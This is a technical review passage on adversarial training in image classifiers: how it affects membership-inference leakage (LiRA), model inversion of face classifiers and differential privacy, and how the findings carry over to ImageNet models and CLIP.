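A model has memorised a training image if it would probably mislabel that image without having trained on it. An image's memorisation score is the probability that a model labels it correctly when it is in the training set minus the probability when it is not. If models label a photo of an oddly posed camel correctly 90% of the time after training on it and 20% of the time otherwise, its score is 0.7. Li and colleagues found that simple threshold attacks were worst at identifying the images with the highest scores.

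### How the likelihood-ratio attack works

The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues published in 2022, addresses this problem by judging each image separately. It compares the target model's confidence on an image with the confidence of other models, some trained on that image and some not.

1. Train many shadow models in the same way as the target model, each on a different random part of the data, so that half of them include the image in question and half don't.
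2. Record each shadow model's confidence p in the correct class and convert it to log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). These values roughly follow a bell curve.
3. Fit one Gaussian to the values from models that trained on the image and another to those from models that didn't.
4. Compute the target model's value for the image and divide its probability density under the first Gaussian by its density under the second.
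5. Guess "member" if this ratio exceeds a threshold.

Here are two invented images, with both Gaussians having a standard deviation of 1.

| Image | Mean log odds if a member | Mean log odds if not | Target's confidence | Target's log odds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual camel | 4 | 1 | 95.3% | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Ordinary car | 6 | 5.5 | 99.7% | 5.8 | 1.03 |

The target model is more confident on the car, but its confidence would be nearly the same whether or not it had trained on that image. Its confidence on the camel is much more typical of a model that trained on the image than of one that didn't. In Li and colleagues' CIFAR-100 test, LiRA's average accuracy was 80.3%, less than five points above the simple threshold attack's, but its detection rate was 25.7%, compared with 0.08% for the threshold attack.

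### Leakage measured with LiRA

Li and colleagues used LiRA to compare standard training with four kinds of adversarial training. For each method, they trained 128 models on random halves of 60,000 images and used ten as targets. Robust accuracy is accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) perturbs the weights as well as the images during training, which makes the loss flatter with respect to the weights.

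| Training | CIFAR-10: robust accuracy | CIFAR-10: detection rate | CIFAR-100: robust accuracy | CIFAR-100: detection rate | SVHN: robust accuracy | SVHN: detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0% | 8.2% | 0.0% | 34.2% | 0.0% | 5.3% |
| PGD adversarial training | 38.8% | 23.8% | 16.9% | 68.6% | 45.2% | 10.6% |
| TRADES | 45.2% | 17.9% | 19.7% | 60.2% | 47.4% | 10.3% |
| PGD with AWP | 45.9% | 10.6% | 23.9% | 39.9% | 43.7% | 8.9% |
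| TRADES with AWP | 48.8% | 12.4% | 23.3% | 57.5% | 46.2% | 8.5% |

Every robust model leaked more on average than the standard one. On CIFAR-10, PGD adversarial training raised the number of training images the attack could identify from about 2,500 to 7,100 out of 30,000, with about 30 false alarms in each case. The increase with AWP was small and could be due to chance, because its detection rate had a standard deviation of 3.5 points across target models.

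Comparing robust models with each other, however, Li and colleagues conclude that greater robustness doesn't necessarily mean greater leakage. On both CIFAR datasets, adding AWP to PGD training made the models more robust and lowered the detection rate by more than 40%. The SVHN results support the conclusion less clearly, because adding AWP lowered robust accuracy there as well as leakage. Within a single method, leakage still tended to rise with the perturbation limit, at least up to 8/255.

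They attribute the extra leakage to memorisation. Adversarial training makes models memorise many images that standard models don't. It has little effect on images that standard models already memorise, since these are easy to identify anyway.

Li and colleagues also argue that leakage depends less on the generalization gap than earlier work suggested. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the two was 0.71 for a simple confidence attack but only 0.22 for LiRA. However, these correlations are for standard models trained with different kinds of data augmentation. For the four robust CIFAR-10 models, the gap in clean accuracy puts the models in the same order as the detection rate. The gap is 17.0 points with PGD training, 16.2 with TRADES, 11.4 with TRADES and AWP, and 10.6 with PGD and AWP. On CIFAR-100, only PGD training and TRADES are out of order. RobustBench's conclusion therefore seems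 to hold reasonably well for adversarially trained models.

The detection rates may not apply to the best current models. Li and colleagues used small networks, trained them for 100 epochs on about 30,000 images (the usual CIFAR training set has 50,000) and don't mention early stopping. Leading models train on millions of synthetic images, which could reduce how much they memorise each real one. However, Li and colleagues' version of LiRA didn't use adversarially perturbed images, so an attacker who combined it with Song and colleagues' method might identify more training images.

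### How much of this carries over to practice

Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, argue that researchers usually test LiRA under conditions that favour the attacker. They did not use adversarial training, so their results apply to robust models only indirectly.

They first object that the target models overfit more than a careful developer would allow. They trained models with stronger data augmentation, dropout and weight decay, and fine-tuned others pretrained on ImageNet. The loss ratio in the table is average test loss divided by average training loss, and the detection rate is again measured at 0.1% false positives.

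| Training | CIFAR-10: test accuracy | CIFAR-10: loss ratio | CIFAR-10: detection rate | CIFAR-100: test accuracy | CIFAR-100: loss ratio | CIFAR-100: detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual LiRA set-up | 93.6% | 71.0 | 10.3% | 69.3% | 10.2 | 15.8% |
| Measures against overfitting | 94.1% | 1.9 | 2.7% | 68.2% | 1.5 | 3.1% |
| The same, with pretraining | 97.0% | 1.4 | 0.5% | 83.6% | 1.8 | 2.4% |

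These measures removed most of the leakage with little or no loss of accuracy. They may well help robust models too, but adversarial training is much more prone to overfitting, so the reduction could be smaller. The loss ratio was strongly related to LiRA's success, and a developer can compute it without running an attack.

The second objection concerns how many of the attacker's candidates are members. Tests usually assume half, but in practice it may be one in a hundred. The share of the attacker's "member" guesses that are correct is

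precision = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

where π is the share of candidates who are members, D is the detection rate and F is the false positive rate. Applying this to Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results gives the following figures.

| Training | 50% are members | 10% are members | 1% are members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8% | 90.1% | 45.3% |
| PGD adversarial training | 99.6% | 96.4% | 70.6% |
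| PGD with AWP | 99.1% | 92.2% | 51.7% |

If few of the tested examples were used in training, more than half of the examples an attacker identifies as the standard model's training data are wrong, while most of those identified for the PGD-trained model are right. Adversarial training can therefore increase both the number of examples an attacker identifies as training data and the fraction of those identifications that are correct.

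These figures still assume that the attacker can set the threshold to give exactly 0.1% false positives on the target. A real attacker has to estimate the threshold from shadow models. Jebreel and colleagues found that this makes little difference for heavily overfitted models but matters for well-trained ones. On CIFAR-10 with measures against overfitting, they aimed for 0.001% false positives and got 0.033% on average. Precision was 91% when a tenth of the candidates were members and 67% when one in a hundred were. With pretraining as well, precision fell to 71% when a tenth were members. A badly overfitted robust model probably resembles the heavily overfitted models more, so having to estimate the threshold may not protect it much.

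LiRA also flagged rather different images when the models were retrained, so a developer can't rely on one run to find the few people most at risk and protect only them. Rankings by risk were more stable.

### Limiting leakage with differential privacy

Measures against overfitting lower the risk but guarantee nothing. Differential privacy gives a guarantee by limiting how much any one training example can change the probability of any outcome of training. The limit depends on a privacy budget B (usually written ε, like the perturbation limit). Apart from a small extra term in most practical versions, every membership inference attack must satisfy

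detection rate ≤ e^B × false positive rate

With a budget of B = 1, no attack can detect more than 0.27% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, compared with the 23.8% that LiRA detected in the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 models. With B above 6.9, the limit exceeds 100%, so the guarantee doesn't restrict attacks at this false positive rate. Jebreel and colleagues consider a budget meaningful only if it is at most 1.

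The usual method, DP-SGD, computes a separate gradient for each example, shortens it if it exceeds a fixed length, and adds random noise to the sum of these gradients. In principle, it combines easily with adversarial training.

1. Attack each image using the current weights.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on each attacked image separately.
3. Shorten the gradients, add the noise and update the weights.

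The attack doesn't weaken the guarantee, because each perturbation depends only on its own image and on weights that the guarantee already covers. This argument wouldn't hold with batch normalisation, which makes each image's gradient depend on the other images in the batch.

The drawbacks of DP-SGD and adversarial training are likely to add up when the two are combined. Jebreel and colleagues point out that DP-SGD is slow and reduces accuracy, and the same is true of adversarial training. Adversarial training also needs a large network to fit the attacked images, but DP-SGD adds noise to every weight's update, so the total noise grows with the size of the network. Each method could also make the model less fair. Hayes cites a 2019 study by Bagdasaryan and colleagues in which differential privacy raised error most for poorly represented groups, and adversarial training already reduces accuracy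 most for the hardest classes.

Some defences against adversarial examples use the mathematics of differential privacy. Lecuyer and colleagues (2019) add noise inside the network to limit how much small changes to the pixels can affect a prediction, but this gives no privacy guarantee for the training set. Song and colleagues found that the method made membership inference more accurate.

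## Can training images be reconstructed more easily from robust models?

Model inversion uses a trained model to reconstruct what one of its classes looks like. In a face recognition model each class is a person, so inversion can produce a recognisable portrait of someone whose photographs were in the training set. Membership inference, by contrast, only reveals whether a single record that the attacker already has was in the training set.

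Robust models probably reveal more recognisable images than standard ones, but the evidence is weaker than for membership inference. In the most recent tests, the result depends on which neural network scores the reconstructions.

### How model inversion works

The simplest reconstruction attack is like an adversarial attack without a perturbation limit. The attacker starts from a plain grey image and repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that raises the logit of the chosen class. On a standard model, this tends to produce meaningless patterns, because many changes that mean nothing to a person also raise the logit.

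Newer attacks avoid this by searching only among realistic images. They use an image generator, a network G that turns a list of numbers v into a picture.

1. The attacker obtains a generator trained on public photographs of other people.
2. They generate many random faces and keep those that the target model most strongly assigns to the person they are after.
3. They adjust v step by step to lower the loss L(G(v), c; θ), where c is that person's class. This requires the target model's weights.
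4. They keep the best of the resulting faces.

Researchers measure success with a judge, a separate classifier that can recognise the same people. The success rate is the share of reconstructions that the judge assigns to the right person. A successful reconstruction has the person's features but need not match any particular training photograph.

### An early comparison on CIFAR-10

Mejia, Gamble and colleagues (2019) reported in *Robust or Private?* that adversarial training makes inversion easier. They attacked two standard CIFAR-10 models and one adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10. Starting from a grey image, the attack took 3 steps to make the standard WideResNet classify the image as a bird, and 1,136 steps to make the robust one do so. The longer search produced a much clearer picture, with a single bird in front of a distinct background.

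The standard model may contain similar information that is harder to extract. When Mejia and colleagues gave it the bird image reconstructed from the robust model, its bird logit was 21, well above the average of 11 on training images. The attack on the standard model had reached a logit of 150, but the resulting image was much less meaningful. Building up the image from coarse to fine detail greatly improved reconstructions from the standard models but not from the robust model.

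This is weak evidence by itself, because it comes from three models and relies mostly on judging the pictures by eye. The robust model had also trained for twice as many epochs as the standard WideResNet and fitted its training images more closely (99.7% accuracy versus 95.7%), so overfitting could have contributed. The pictures mostly showed what was typical of a class. Aeroplanes had blue skies behind them, but dogs, whose backgrounds vary more in the training set, had only contrasting colours.

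### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that models learn two kinds of feature, which may explain the difference. A robust feature still indicates the right class after a small perturbation. A non-robust feature also helps classify new images, but people can't see it, and a small perturbation can make it indicate the wrong class.

Suppose a model tells two people apart by the width of the face and by a faint pixel pattern. The width averages +1 for Anna and −1 for Beth, and the pattern averages +0.02 and −0.02. If the pattern varies much less between photographs, it can be just as reliable as the width. But an attacker who can change each value by 0.03 lowers Anna's width only to 0.97, while her pattern falls to −0.01, which indicates Beth.

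Adversarial training makes the model rely on the width, so inverting the model should recover something about Anna's face. Inverting a model that relied only on the pattern would recover the pattern instead.

### Leakage and robustness in three defences

*Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy* (Torp, Smith and Breuer, 2026) used this idea to explain why some defences against model inversion work. It studied three defences that aim to reduce how much information a model holds about its training images. MID and BiDO penalise such information during training, while TL-DMI starts from a publicly pretrained network and trains only its later layers on the private images.

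The table shows their results for a ResNet-152 trained to recognise the 530 celebrities in the FaceScrub dataset. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack under ℓ∞ limits, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.0005 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.0025 | Successful reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8% | 89.9% | 12.2% | 88.2% |
| BiDO | 92.8% | 84.7% | 12.1% | 78.0% |
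| MID | 95.0% | 77.0% | 0.6% | 39.1% |
| TL-DMI | 91.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 19.0% |

The defences that prevented more reconstructions also made the model easier to fool with adversarial examples. Across 18 models, covering two architectures and two face datasets, a linear equation predicted the reconstruction rate from clean accuracy and robust accuracy at three perturbation limits, with an R² of about 0.95. Clean accuracy added almost nothing to the prediction. In one version of the equation, each percentage-point drop in the reconstruction rate went with a 0.31-point drop in robust accuracy at ε = 0.0025.

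All of these models were trained without a defence against adversarial examples, and none is robust in the usual sense. At the common limit of 8/255, or about 0.031, their robust accuracy is zero or close to it. Even ε = 0.0025 is less than one step on the 0 to 255 scale of pixel values. The comparison is therefore between more and less fragile models. Also, an equation with five fitted coefficients can match 18 models closely without predicting new ones well.

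### Training a model to be fragile

To test whether non-robust features actually prevent reconstruction, Torp and colleagues designed anti-adversarial training, which rewards a model for using them:

min over θ of the average of [ L(x, y; θ) + λ · min over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y′; θ) ]

Here y is the correct person, say Anna, and y′ is a different person chosen at random, say Beth. For each photograph of Anna, the method finds a tiny perturbation that makes the model answer "Beth". It then trains the model to answer "Anna" for the original photograph and "Beth" for the perturbed one. Both photographs look like Anna, so the model can learn to answer "Beth" only by using details that people can't see. The weight λ sets how much the perturbed photographs count in training.

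They trained ten ResNet-152 models on FaceScrub and randomly chose half to receive this treatment. It reduced successful reconstructions from 84% to 6.5%.

Anti-adversarial training severely reduced robustness. In the main results, the ResNet-152 trained this way had 93.9% clean accuracy, two points below the undefended model. But at a perturbation limit of ε = 0.00001, about one four-hundredth of a step in pixel value, its robust accuracy was 11.9%, compared with 96.0% for the undefended model. Even the mildest reported setting, λ = 0.01, gave only 30.7% robust accuracy at that limit, and 9.9% of reconstructions succeeded.

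The random assignment is good evidence that the training method caused the drop in reconstructions. It is weaker evidence that non-robust features explain the drop, because the method could also have made the model's gradients harder for the attack to follow. Later tests make this less likely, since stronger attacks raised the success rate by at most about two points on four models trained this way.

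### Is memorisation the cause?

Torp and colleagues present three experiments against the view that inversion works because a model holds too much information about its training images. Developers of the three defences had assumed this.

- **Reducing the measured information.** BiDO penalises a statistical measure of how strongly the network's internal features depend on the input image. With its usual settings, it didn't lower this measure. A retuned version lowered it from about 72 to below 10 at three of four points in the network, but 81.5% of reconstructions still succeeded.
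- **Forcing the model to memorise.** They shuffled the labels of the training photographs, so the model could only learn them by heart. It reached 99.6% accuracy on the training set and 0.1% on new photographs. The attack failed, and its reconstructions were much further from the training photographs than those from a normally trained model.
- **Hiding most of each image.** They deleted 97.8% of the pixels in every training photograph before training. The attack still succeeded 59.2% of the time, compared with 63.4% for a model of similar accuracy trained on complete photographs.

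The experiment with shuffled labels shows how different the two privacy attacks are. An attacker who knew those labels could identify the training photographs almost perfectly just by checking which ones the model classified correctly. But the experiment is weaker evidence about inversion than it seems, because each class now contained photographs of many different people and there was no single face to reconstruct.

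Deleting 97.8% of the pixels still leaves about 1,100 per photograph, slightly more than in a whole CIFAR-10 image. The generator has already learned what faces generally look like, so it can fill in the rest. This outside knowledge undermines some theoretical privacy guarantees, which assume that the attacker has none.

Given these experiments, memorisation is unlikely to be the main cause of this kind of reconstruction. It can still matter for other attacks, and Li and colleagues say it is why robust models are more vulnerable to membership inference.

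### Adversarially trained models and the choice of judge

*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Smith, Torp and Breuer, 2026) tested whether adversarially trained models leak the most, as they should if robust features make faces easier to reconstruct. It also tested several other defences and training methods. With the standard attack and judge, the robust models leaked less than the undefended one.

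The equation from the earlier paper also predicted poorly, with a pseudo-R² (a version of R² for proportions) of only 0.32 on 32 models not used to fit it. Smith and colleagues suspected that the measurements were at fault and changed two things.

They first strengthened the attack by replacing its loss function and making its steps ten times larger. One of the new losses keeps pushing the image towards the chosen person even when the target model is already almost certain. This helps against NegLS, a defence that makes models overconfident and so leaves the usual attack with little gradient to follow. On FaceScrub, the success rate against NegLS rose from 10.5% to 69.2%. NegLS had therefore seemed private largely because the original attack failed, much as Raina and colleagues found that overconfident text classifiers seemed robust when they were not.

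They also added a second judge, with the same architecture as the first but adversarially trained. Both judges recognise real photographs well, with 96.9% and 93.3% accuracy on FaceScrub. The table gives the success rates for ResNet-152 models on that dataset. The "strongest attack" columns show the highest rate among the standard attack and the two new versions.

| Model | Standard attack, standard judge | Standard attack, robust judge | Strongest attack, standard judge | Strongest attack, robust judge |
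|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 82.3% | 46.3% | 96.9% | 76.4% |
| Adversarial training, ε = 0.01 | 67.6% | 93.4% | 84.2% | 97.0% |
| Adversarial training, ε = 0.031 | 43.0% | 90.1% | 63.2% | 96.0% |

For the model trained at ε = 0.031, the same reconstructions have a success rate of 43% or 90%, depending on the judge. Changing the judge also reverses whether this model or the undefended one has the higher success rate, even with the strongest attacks. The same reversal occurred with another inversion attack, IF-GMI, and on CelebA, a second set of celebrity photographs.

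Smith and colleagues don't treat either judge as correct. Each may favour reconstructions from models that use features like its own. A standard judge can accept a face because of patterns invisible to people, and it can miss a likeness that a person would notice. The robust judge should be closer to human perception, but asking people to match the reconstructions to photographs would be a more direct test.

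Each judge found a large gap between robust and undefended models, but a third measure in the same study supports neither result. It uses FaceNet, a separate face recognition network, to measure how far each reconstruction is from the nearest training photograph of that person. Under the standard attack, the average distance was 0.806 for the undefended model, 0.758 for the model trained at ε = 0.01 and 0.849 for the one trained at ε = 0.031. Under the strongest attack, the undefended model's reconstructions were the closest of the three, at 0.712.

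Of the two robust models, the one trained at ε = 0.031 was more robust but leaked less according to both judges. Its robust accuracy at the usual limit of 8/255 was 12.8%, compared with 0.2% for the other model. The difference in leakage was more than 20 points with the standard judge but only one to three points with the robust judge. Even if robust models leak more than standard ones, leakage need not keep rising with robustness.

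### How well robustness predicts leakage

The relation between robustness and leakage generalised better with the stronger attacks and the robust judge. Smith and colleagues fitted a new equation to 16 models that had either no defence or one of the original three, then tested it on the same 32 other models. The typical error is the root mean square error in percentage points.

| Equation | Attack | Judge | Pseudo-R² | Typical error |
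|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | Standard | Standard | 0.32 | 34 points |
| Refitted | Standard | Standard | 0.60 | 28 points |
| Refitted | Strongest | Standard | 0.66 | 21 points |
| Refitted | Standard | Robust | 0.70 | 16 points |
| Refitted | Strongest | Robust | 0.74 | 16 points |

Refitting the equation accounts for about two thirds of the rise in pseudo-R², with the attack and the judge unchanged. The new measurements reduce the typical error more than refitting does, and most of that reduction comes from the robust judge alone. The evidence that robustness predicts leakage across many kinds of training therefore depends heavily on whether that judge is accurate.

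Smith and colleagues suggest that the link comes from perceptually aligned gradients. An attack that uses a generator can only move from one realistic face to another, so it needs gradients that point towards realistic changes. They scored how well each model's gradients matched the changes the generator could make, on a scale from 0 to 1. The two robust FaceScrub models scored 0.42 and 0.39, compared with 0.14 for the undefended model. But across all the models, the score predicted leakage poorly, with a pseudo-R² of 0.09 on the 32 held-out models. The score depends on the path a particular attack takes, so it may explain the robust models better than it explains the other defences.

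### Other settings

The two 2026 papers come from the same research group and share many trained models. The first appeared at ICLR, and the second is an October 2026 preprint. Both focus on face classifiers and give the attacker the model's weights and a generator suited to faces. Mejia and colleagues provide independent support from a different dataset, but their measurements are much weaker.

Differential privacy protects less against reconstruction than against membership inference if it covers each photograph separately. The CelebA models used about 30 photographs per person, so a privacy budget of 1 per photograph becomes about 30 per person, which is far too high to be a useful guarantee. Protecting a person's likeness would require a guarantee that covers all their photographs at once.

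Federated learning is exposed to a different kind of reconstruction. Several participants train a shared model by sending updates instead of their data, and an attacker who sees one participant's gradients tries to recover the exact images used to compute them. Model inversion needs only the finished model and recovers a typical likeness. Torp and colleagues leave open how robustness affects gradient-based reconstruction, and this can't be inferred from their results, because an update depends on specific images in a way that a finished model's representation of a class does not.

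## Do the findings hold for larger models and for language?

Most research on the side effects of adversarial training uses small images and convolutional networks. In larger ImageNet models, including transformers, adversarial training again lowers accuracy on clean images and raises it on drawings, but it makes most of these models less accurate on corrupted images. Its effect on calibration depends on which models the comparison includes. CLIP, which classifies images by matching them with text, loses 10 to 21 points of average accuracy when researchers fine-tune it to resist attacks. Robustness means something different for chatbots, so the image results can't show how adversarial training would change them.

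### Eleven pairs of ImageNet models

Hesse and colleagues measured nine properties of 326 ImageNet models: clean accuracy, the shares of that accuracy kept on attacked, on corrupted and on restyled images, calibration error, evenness across classes, object focus, shape bias and number of parameters. They left out detection of unfamiliar inputs because the result would depend on the detector as well as the model.

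The 11 pairs of adversarially trained and standard models range from a ResNet-50 to large ConvNeXts and transformers. In the table, the share of accuracy kept is accuracy on the altered images divided by clean accuracy. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if adversarial training had no effect.

| Property | Standard | Adversarially trained | p-value |
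|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 82% | 74% | below 0.05 |
| Accuracy kept under attack | 12% | 52% | below 0.05 |
| Accuracy kept on corrupted images | 66% | 62% | above 0.2 |
| Accuracy kept on restyled images | 60% | 63% | above 0.2 |
| Calibration error | 0.0056 | 0.0068 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Class balance | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.05 to 0.1 |

Of the remaining properties, only shape bias changed clearly. Hesse and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves robustness to restyled images, but a three-point difference across 11 pairs could easily be chance. Multiplying the robustness scores by clean accuracy shows that accuracy falls with adversarial training, from about 54% to 46% on corrupted images and from about 49% to 47% on restyled ones.

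Class balance is one minus the typical spread between classes, so the spread in clean accuracy and confidence grew from about 20 to 22 points. This effect is in the same direction as on CIFAR-10 but much smaller.

The calibration errors look tiny because each is the geometric mean of the ECE and a second error that averages over all 1,000 classes, most of which get a probability near zero. For example, an ECE of 0.05 and a second error of 0.0006 give 0.0055.

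Hesse and colleagues found that adversarial training tended to make calibration worse, whereas Grabinski and colleagues had found an improvement on ImageNet. Hesse and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with only three pairs of ResNets, similar to those in the earlier study. The average ECE was 27% for the standard models and 9% for the robust ones, so the choice of models can reverse the result. The 27% is surprisingly high, since the standard ResNet-50 has a combined error of only 0.0021, lower than the average of any group in the study. One or two unusual networks may account for most of it.

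### Correlations across hundreds of models

Across all 326 models, those with higher clean accuracy tended to be more adversarially robust, although adversarial training lowered clean accuracy in the 11 pairs. These findings are compatible because most of the 326 models are standard, so the correlation mainly reflects differences among standard models rather than the effect of adversarial training.

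Adversarial robustness had no significant correlation with calibration or with the accuracy kept on corrupted images (p = 0.84) or restyled ones (p = 0.15), but it rose with shape bias. Clean accuracy was strongly correlated with class balance, so some of the unevenness across classes in robust models may come from their lower clean accuracy.

The study's main measure of adversarial robustness is fairly weak, since it combines a single-step attack with ten-step PGD. By this measure, networks trained for 600 epochs with a modern recipe, but without adversarial examples, kept 47% of their accuracy. That is almost as much as the adversarially trained models' 52%. Under AutoAttack, the first group kept 5% and the second 68%. (The two tests evidently use different perturbation limits, because AutoAttack would otherwise not leave the adversarially trained models with more accuracy than PGD does.)

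Hesse and colleagues report that the significant correlations stayed the same when they switched to AutoAttack. But AutoAttack reduces the accuracy of nearly every standard model to almost zero, so a ranking of these models depends on small differences between them.

The correlations also differ between subgroups of models. More adversarially robust convolutional networks kept less of their accuracy on corrupted and restyled images, while more robust transformers kept more. The negative correlation appeared in convolutional networks trained on the usual ImageNet but not in those trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger version with 14 million images.

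The networks trained with the modern recipe may have contributed to this pattern, because they combine high apparent robustness with very low accuracy on corrupted images. Their accuracy on these images was only 6% of their clean accuracy, which implies an accuracy of about 5%. Taori and colleagues measured nearly 22% for AlexNet, a much older and weaker network, so the 6% figure may be a measurement error.

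Pretraining can create a misleading correlation too. For 16 transformers, pretraining on ImageNet-21K raised the accuracy kept on corrupted images from 69% to 75% and cut the calibration error from 0.0046 to 0.0027, but it lowered the accuracy kept under attack from 21% to 17%. In a collection that mixes transformers with and without this pretraining, adversarial robustness will therefore seem to conflict with calibration and robustness to corruption, even if none of the three affects the others.

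### Adjusting for clean accuracy

A larger experiment tested whether adversarial robustness predicts accuracy on shifted data once clean accuracy is taken into account. In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022), Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks from nine pretrained architectures. They used 172 pairs of datasets, each with one dataset for training and a shifted one for testing. None of the networks was adversarially trained, so these results compare standard models with each other.

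As with effective robustness, they predicted accuracy on shifted data from clean accuracy, then checked whether adversarial robustness correlated with the prediction errors. Here are four invented models.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Shifted accuracy | Predicted from clean accuracy | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 20% | 51% | 50% | +1 |
| B | 70% | 30% | 49% | 50% | −1 |
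| C | 90% | 40% | 69% | 70% | −1 |
| D | 90% | 50% | 71% | 70% | +1 |

Accuracy under attack has a rank correlation of 0.8 with accuracy under distribution shift but zero with the prediction error. It seems informative about shifted accuracy only because models with higher clean accuracy do better under both attack and shift.

Wenzel and colleagues similarly found that clean accuracy fully explained the correlation between adversarial robustness and accuracy on shifted data. Accuracy on artificially corrupted images also added little information beyond clean accuracy. Accuracy on a third, differently shifted dataset added the most, so a developer who expects natural shifts should test on real examples of them.

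Before any adjustment, however, adversarial robustness was highly correlated with accuracy on corrupted images. It also carried over to shifted data better than any other property measured. The networks that were hardest to attack on the original data tended to be hardest to attack on the shifted data. *OODRobustBench* found the same for adversarially trained models. Calibration carried over worst, so good calibration on the original data does not guarantee good calibration elsewhere.

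The experiment also limits the use of effective robustness, which assumes that clean accuracy predicts shifted accuracy. That assumption held for only some of the dataset pairs. For other pairs, models with nearly identical clean accuracy differed widely on the shifted data, all the models failed on it, or clean and shifted accuracy had no visible relationship. Effective robustness measures a model's distance from a fitted line, which means little when the other models don't lie near the line either.

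### The same architecture trained in different ways

Comparing standard and adversarially trained versions of the same network avoids some of these problems. In *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) tested 55 ImageNet models on the ARES-Bench benchmark. They adversarially trained several networks at the usual ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, and 11 of these also had a standard version trained without extra data. Averaging their published results over these 11 architectures gives the following changes.

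| Test images | Average change with adversarial training | Architectures that improved |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, unmodified | −6.8 points | 0 of 11 |
| ImageNetV2 (new photographs) | −7.9 | 0 |
| ObjectNet (new backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints) | −7.7 | 0 |
| ImageNet-V (objects from difficult viewpoints) | −6.6 | 0 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that fool a standard ResNet-50) | −12.3 | 1 |
| ImageNet-C (common corruptions, 100 minus mCE) | −9.5 | 1 |
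| ImageNet-R (cartoons, sculptures and other renditions) | +7.0 | 10 |
| Stylized-ImageNet (altered textures) | +4.7 | 11 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | +3.4 | 8 |

Adversarial training clearly helped when images kept their shapes but lost their usual texture, and it hurt in nearly every other case. On ImageNet-A, it improved only the ResNet-50, whose standard version scores almost zero because the dataset was built from images that ResNet-50 models misclassified.

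Liu and colleagues also measured how much fine detail each network needs by removing high frequencies from an image and finding the narrowest band of low frequencies with which the network still classified it correctly. On their scale, the average fell from 32.1 for the standard ResNet-50 to 22.8 for the robust one, and from 28.1 to 21.6 for the transformer Swin-B. Large robust models therefore also rely more on coarse structure than standard ones do, which fits Yin and colleagues' explanation for CIFAR-10.

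Results for two of the networks show that extra training data helps more broadly than adversarial training does. The extra data was ImageNet-21K, used for pretraining.

| Network and training | Clean | ObjectNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C (100 minus mCE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, standard | 75.8% | 13.2% | 32.8% | 34.3 |
| ViT-B, adversarial | 73.4% | 12.7% | 50.7% | 36.6 |
| ViT-B, pretrained | 84.6% | 27.4% | 56.8% | 57.5 |
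| ConvNeXt-L, standard | 84.3% | 27.1% | 53.5% | 55.4 |
| ConvNeXt-L, adversarial | 78.1% | 17.7% | 59.4% | 40.7 |
| ConvNeXt-L, pretrained | 86.6% | 30.6% | 64.2% | 63.7 |

Of the 11 networks, only the ViT-B did better on corrupted images with adversarial training. Liu and colleagues suggest that transformers of this type make few assumptions about images, so adversarial examples act as useful extra data. If so, the benefit should shrink when the network has enough ordinary data, but testing this would require adversarially training the pretrained version too.

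They ran that test on Swin-B. Starting from ImageNet-21K weights made adversarial training faster, but robust accuracy was 57.4%, compared with 57.3% when starting from scratch. That difference is too small to be meaningful, because they measured robust accuracy on only 1,000 images. Clean accuracy rose by less than a percentage point, to 77.5%. Adversarial training therefore seems to erase much of the benefit of pretraining, at least when the adversarial training lasts long enough to train a network from scratch.

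Liu and colleagues conclude that, for a given architecture, adversarial robustness trades off against robustness to natural changes. Hesse and colleagues report that what appears to be a later version of the same study found the opposite, a positive correlation, and they reproduced this finding with a similar set of models. The rank correlation of adversarial robustness was 0.65 with robustness to corruptions and 0.69 with robustness to restyled images.

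The trade-off between adversarial robustness and robustness to natural changes appears when we compare each robust model with its standard version. In ARES-Bench, adversarial training lowered average accuracy over the ten test sets for 9 of the 11 networks. But among the adversarially trained models, the two kinds of robustness rise together. The ResNet-50 had 34.1% robust accuracy and averaged 30.2% on the ten test sets, while the transformer Swin-L had 62.3% and 44.7%. Larger and newer networks are better at both, so the two can be positively correlated across architectures even if adversarial training makes most networks worse on natural changes.

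### How CLIP classifies images and how attacks change its answers

CLIP has one encoder that turns images into vectors and another that does the same for text. To classify an image, it compares the image's vector with those of prompts such as "a photo of a cat" and chooses the prompt whose vector is most similar. This is called zero-shot classification because the developer can supply new classes without training the model on them.

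The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, and each logit is this similarity divided by a temperature. With a temperature of 0.01, similarities of 0.30 to "cat" and 0.27 to "dog" give logits of 30 and 27, so the model assigns "cat" a probability of 95%. If an attack lowers the similarity to "cat" and raises the similarity to "dog" by 0.02 each, the model assigns "dog" a probability of 73%.

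Vision-language models like CLIP can resist changes in image style without resisting adversarial attacks. Hesse and colleagues found that 24 such models had the same average accuracy on restyled images as on ordinary ones, while standard models with the same image networks kept 56% of their accuracy. Under AutoAttack, however, the vision-language models kept 1% of their accuracy and the standard models kept 9%.

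Two methods of adversarial fine-tuning have become common baselines. Both leave the text encoder unchanged and train the image encoder to match attacked images to a target, but they use different targets.

- **TeCoA** uses labelled images and pulls each attacked image towards the prompt for its correct class. It minimises the average of max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of −log p_y(x + δ), where p_y is the probability of the correct prompt.
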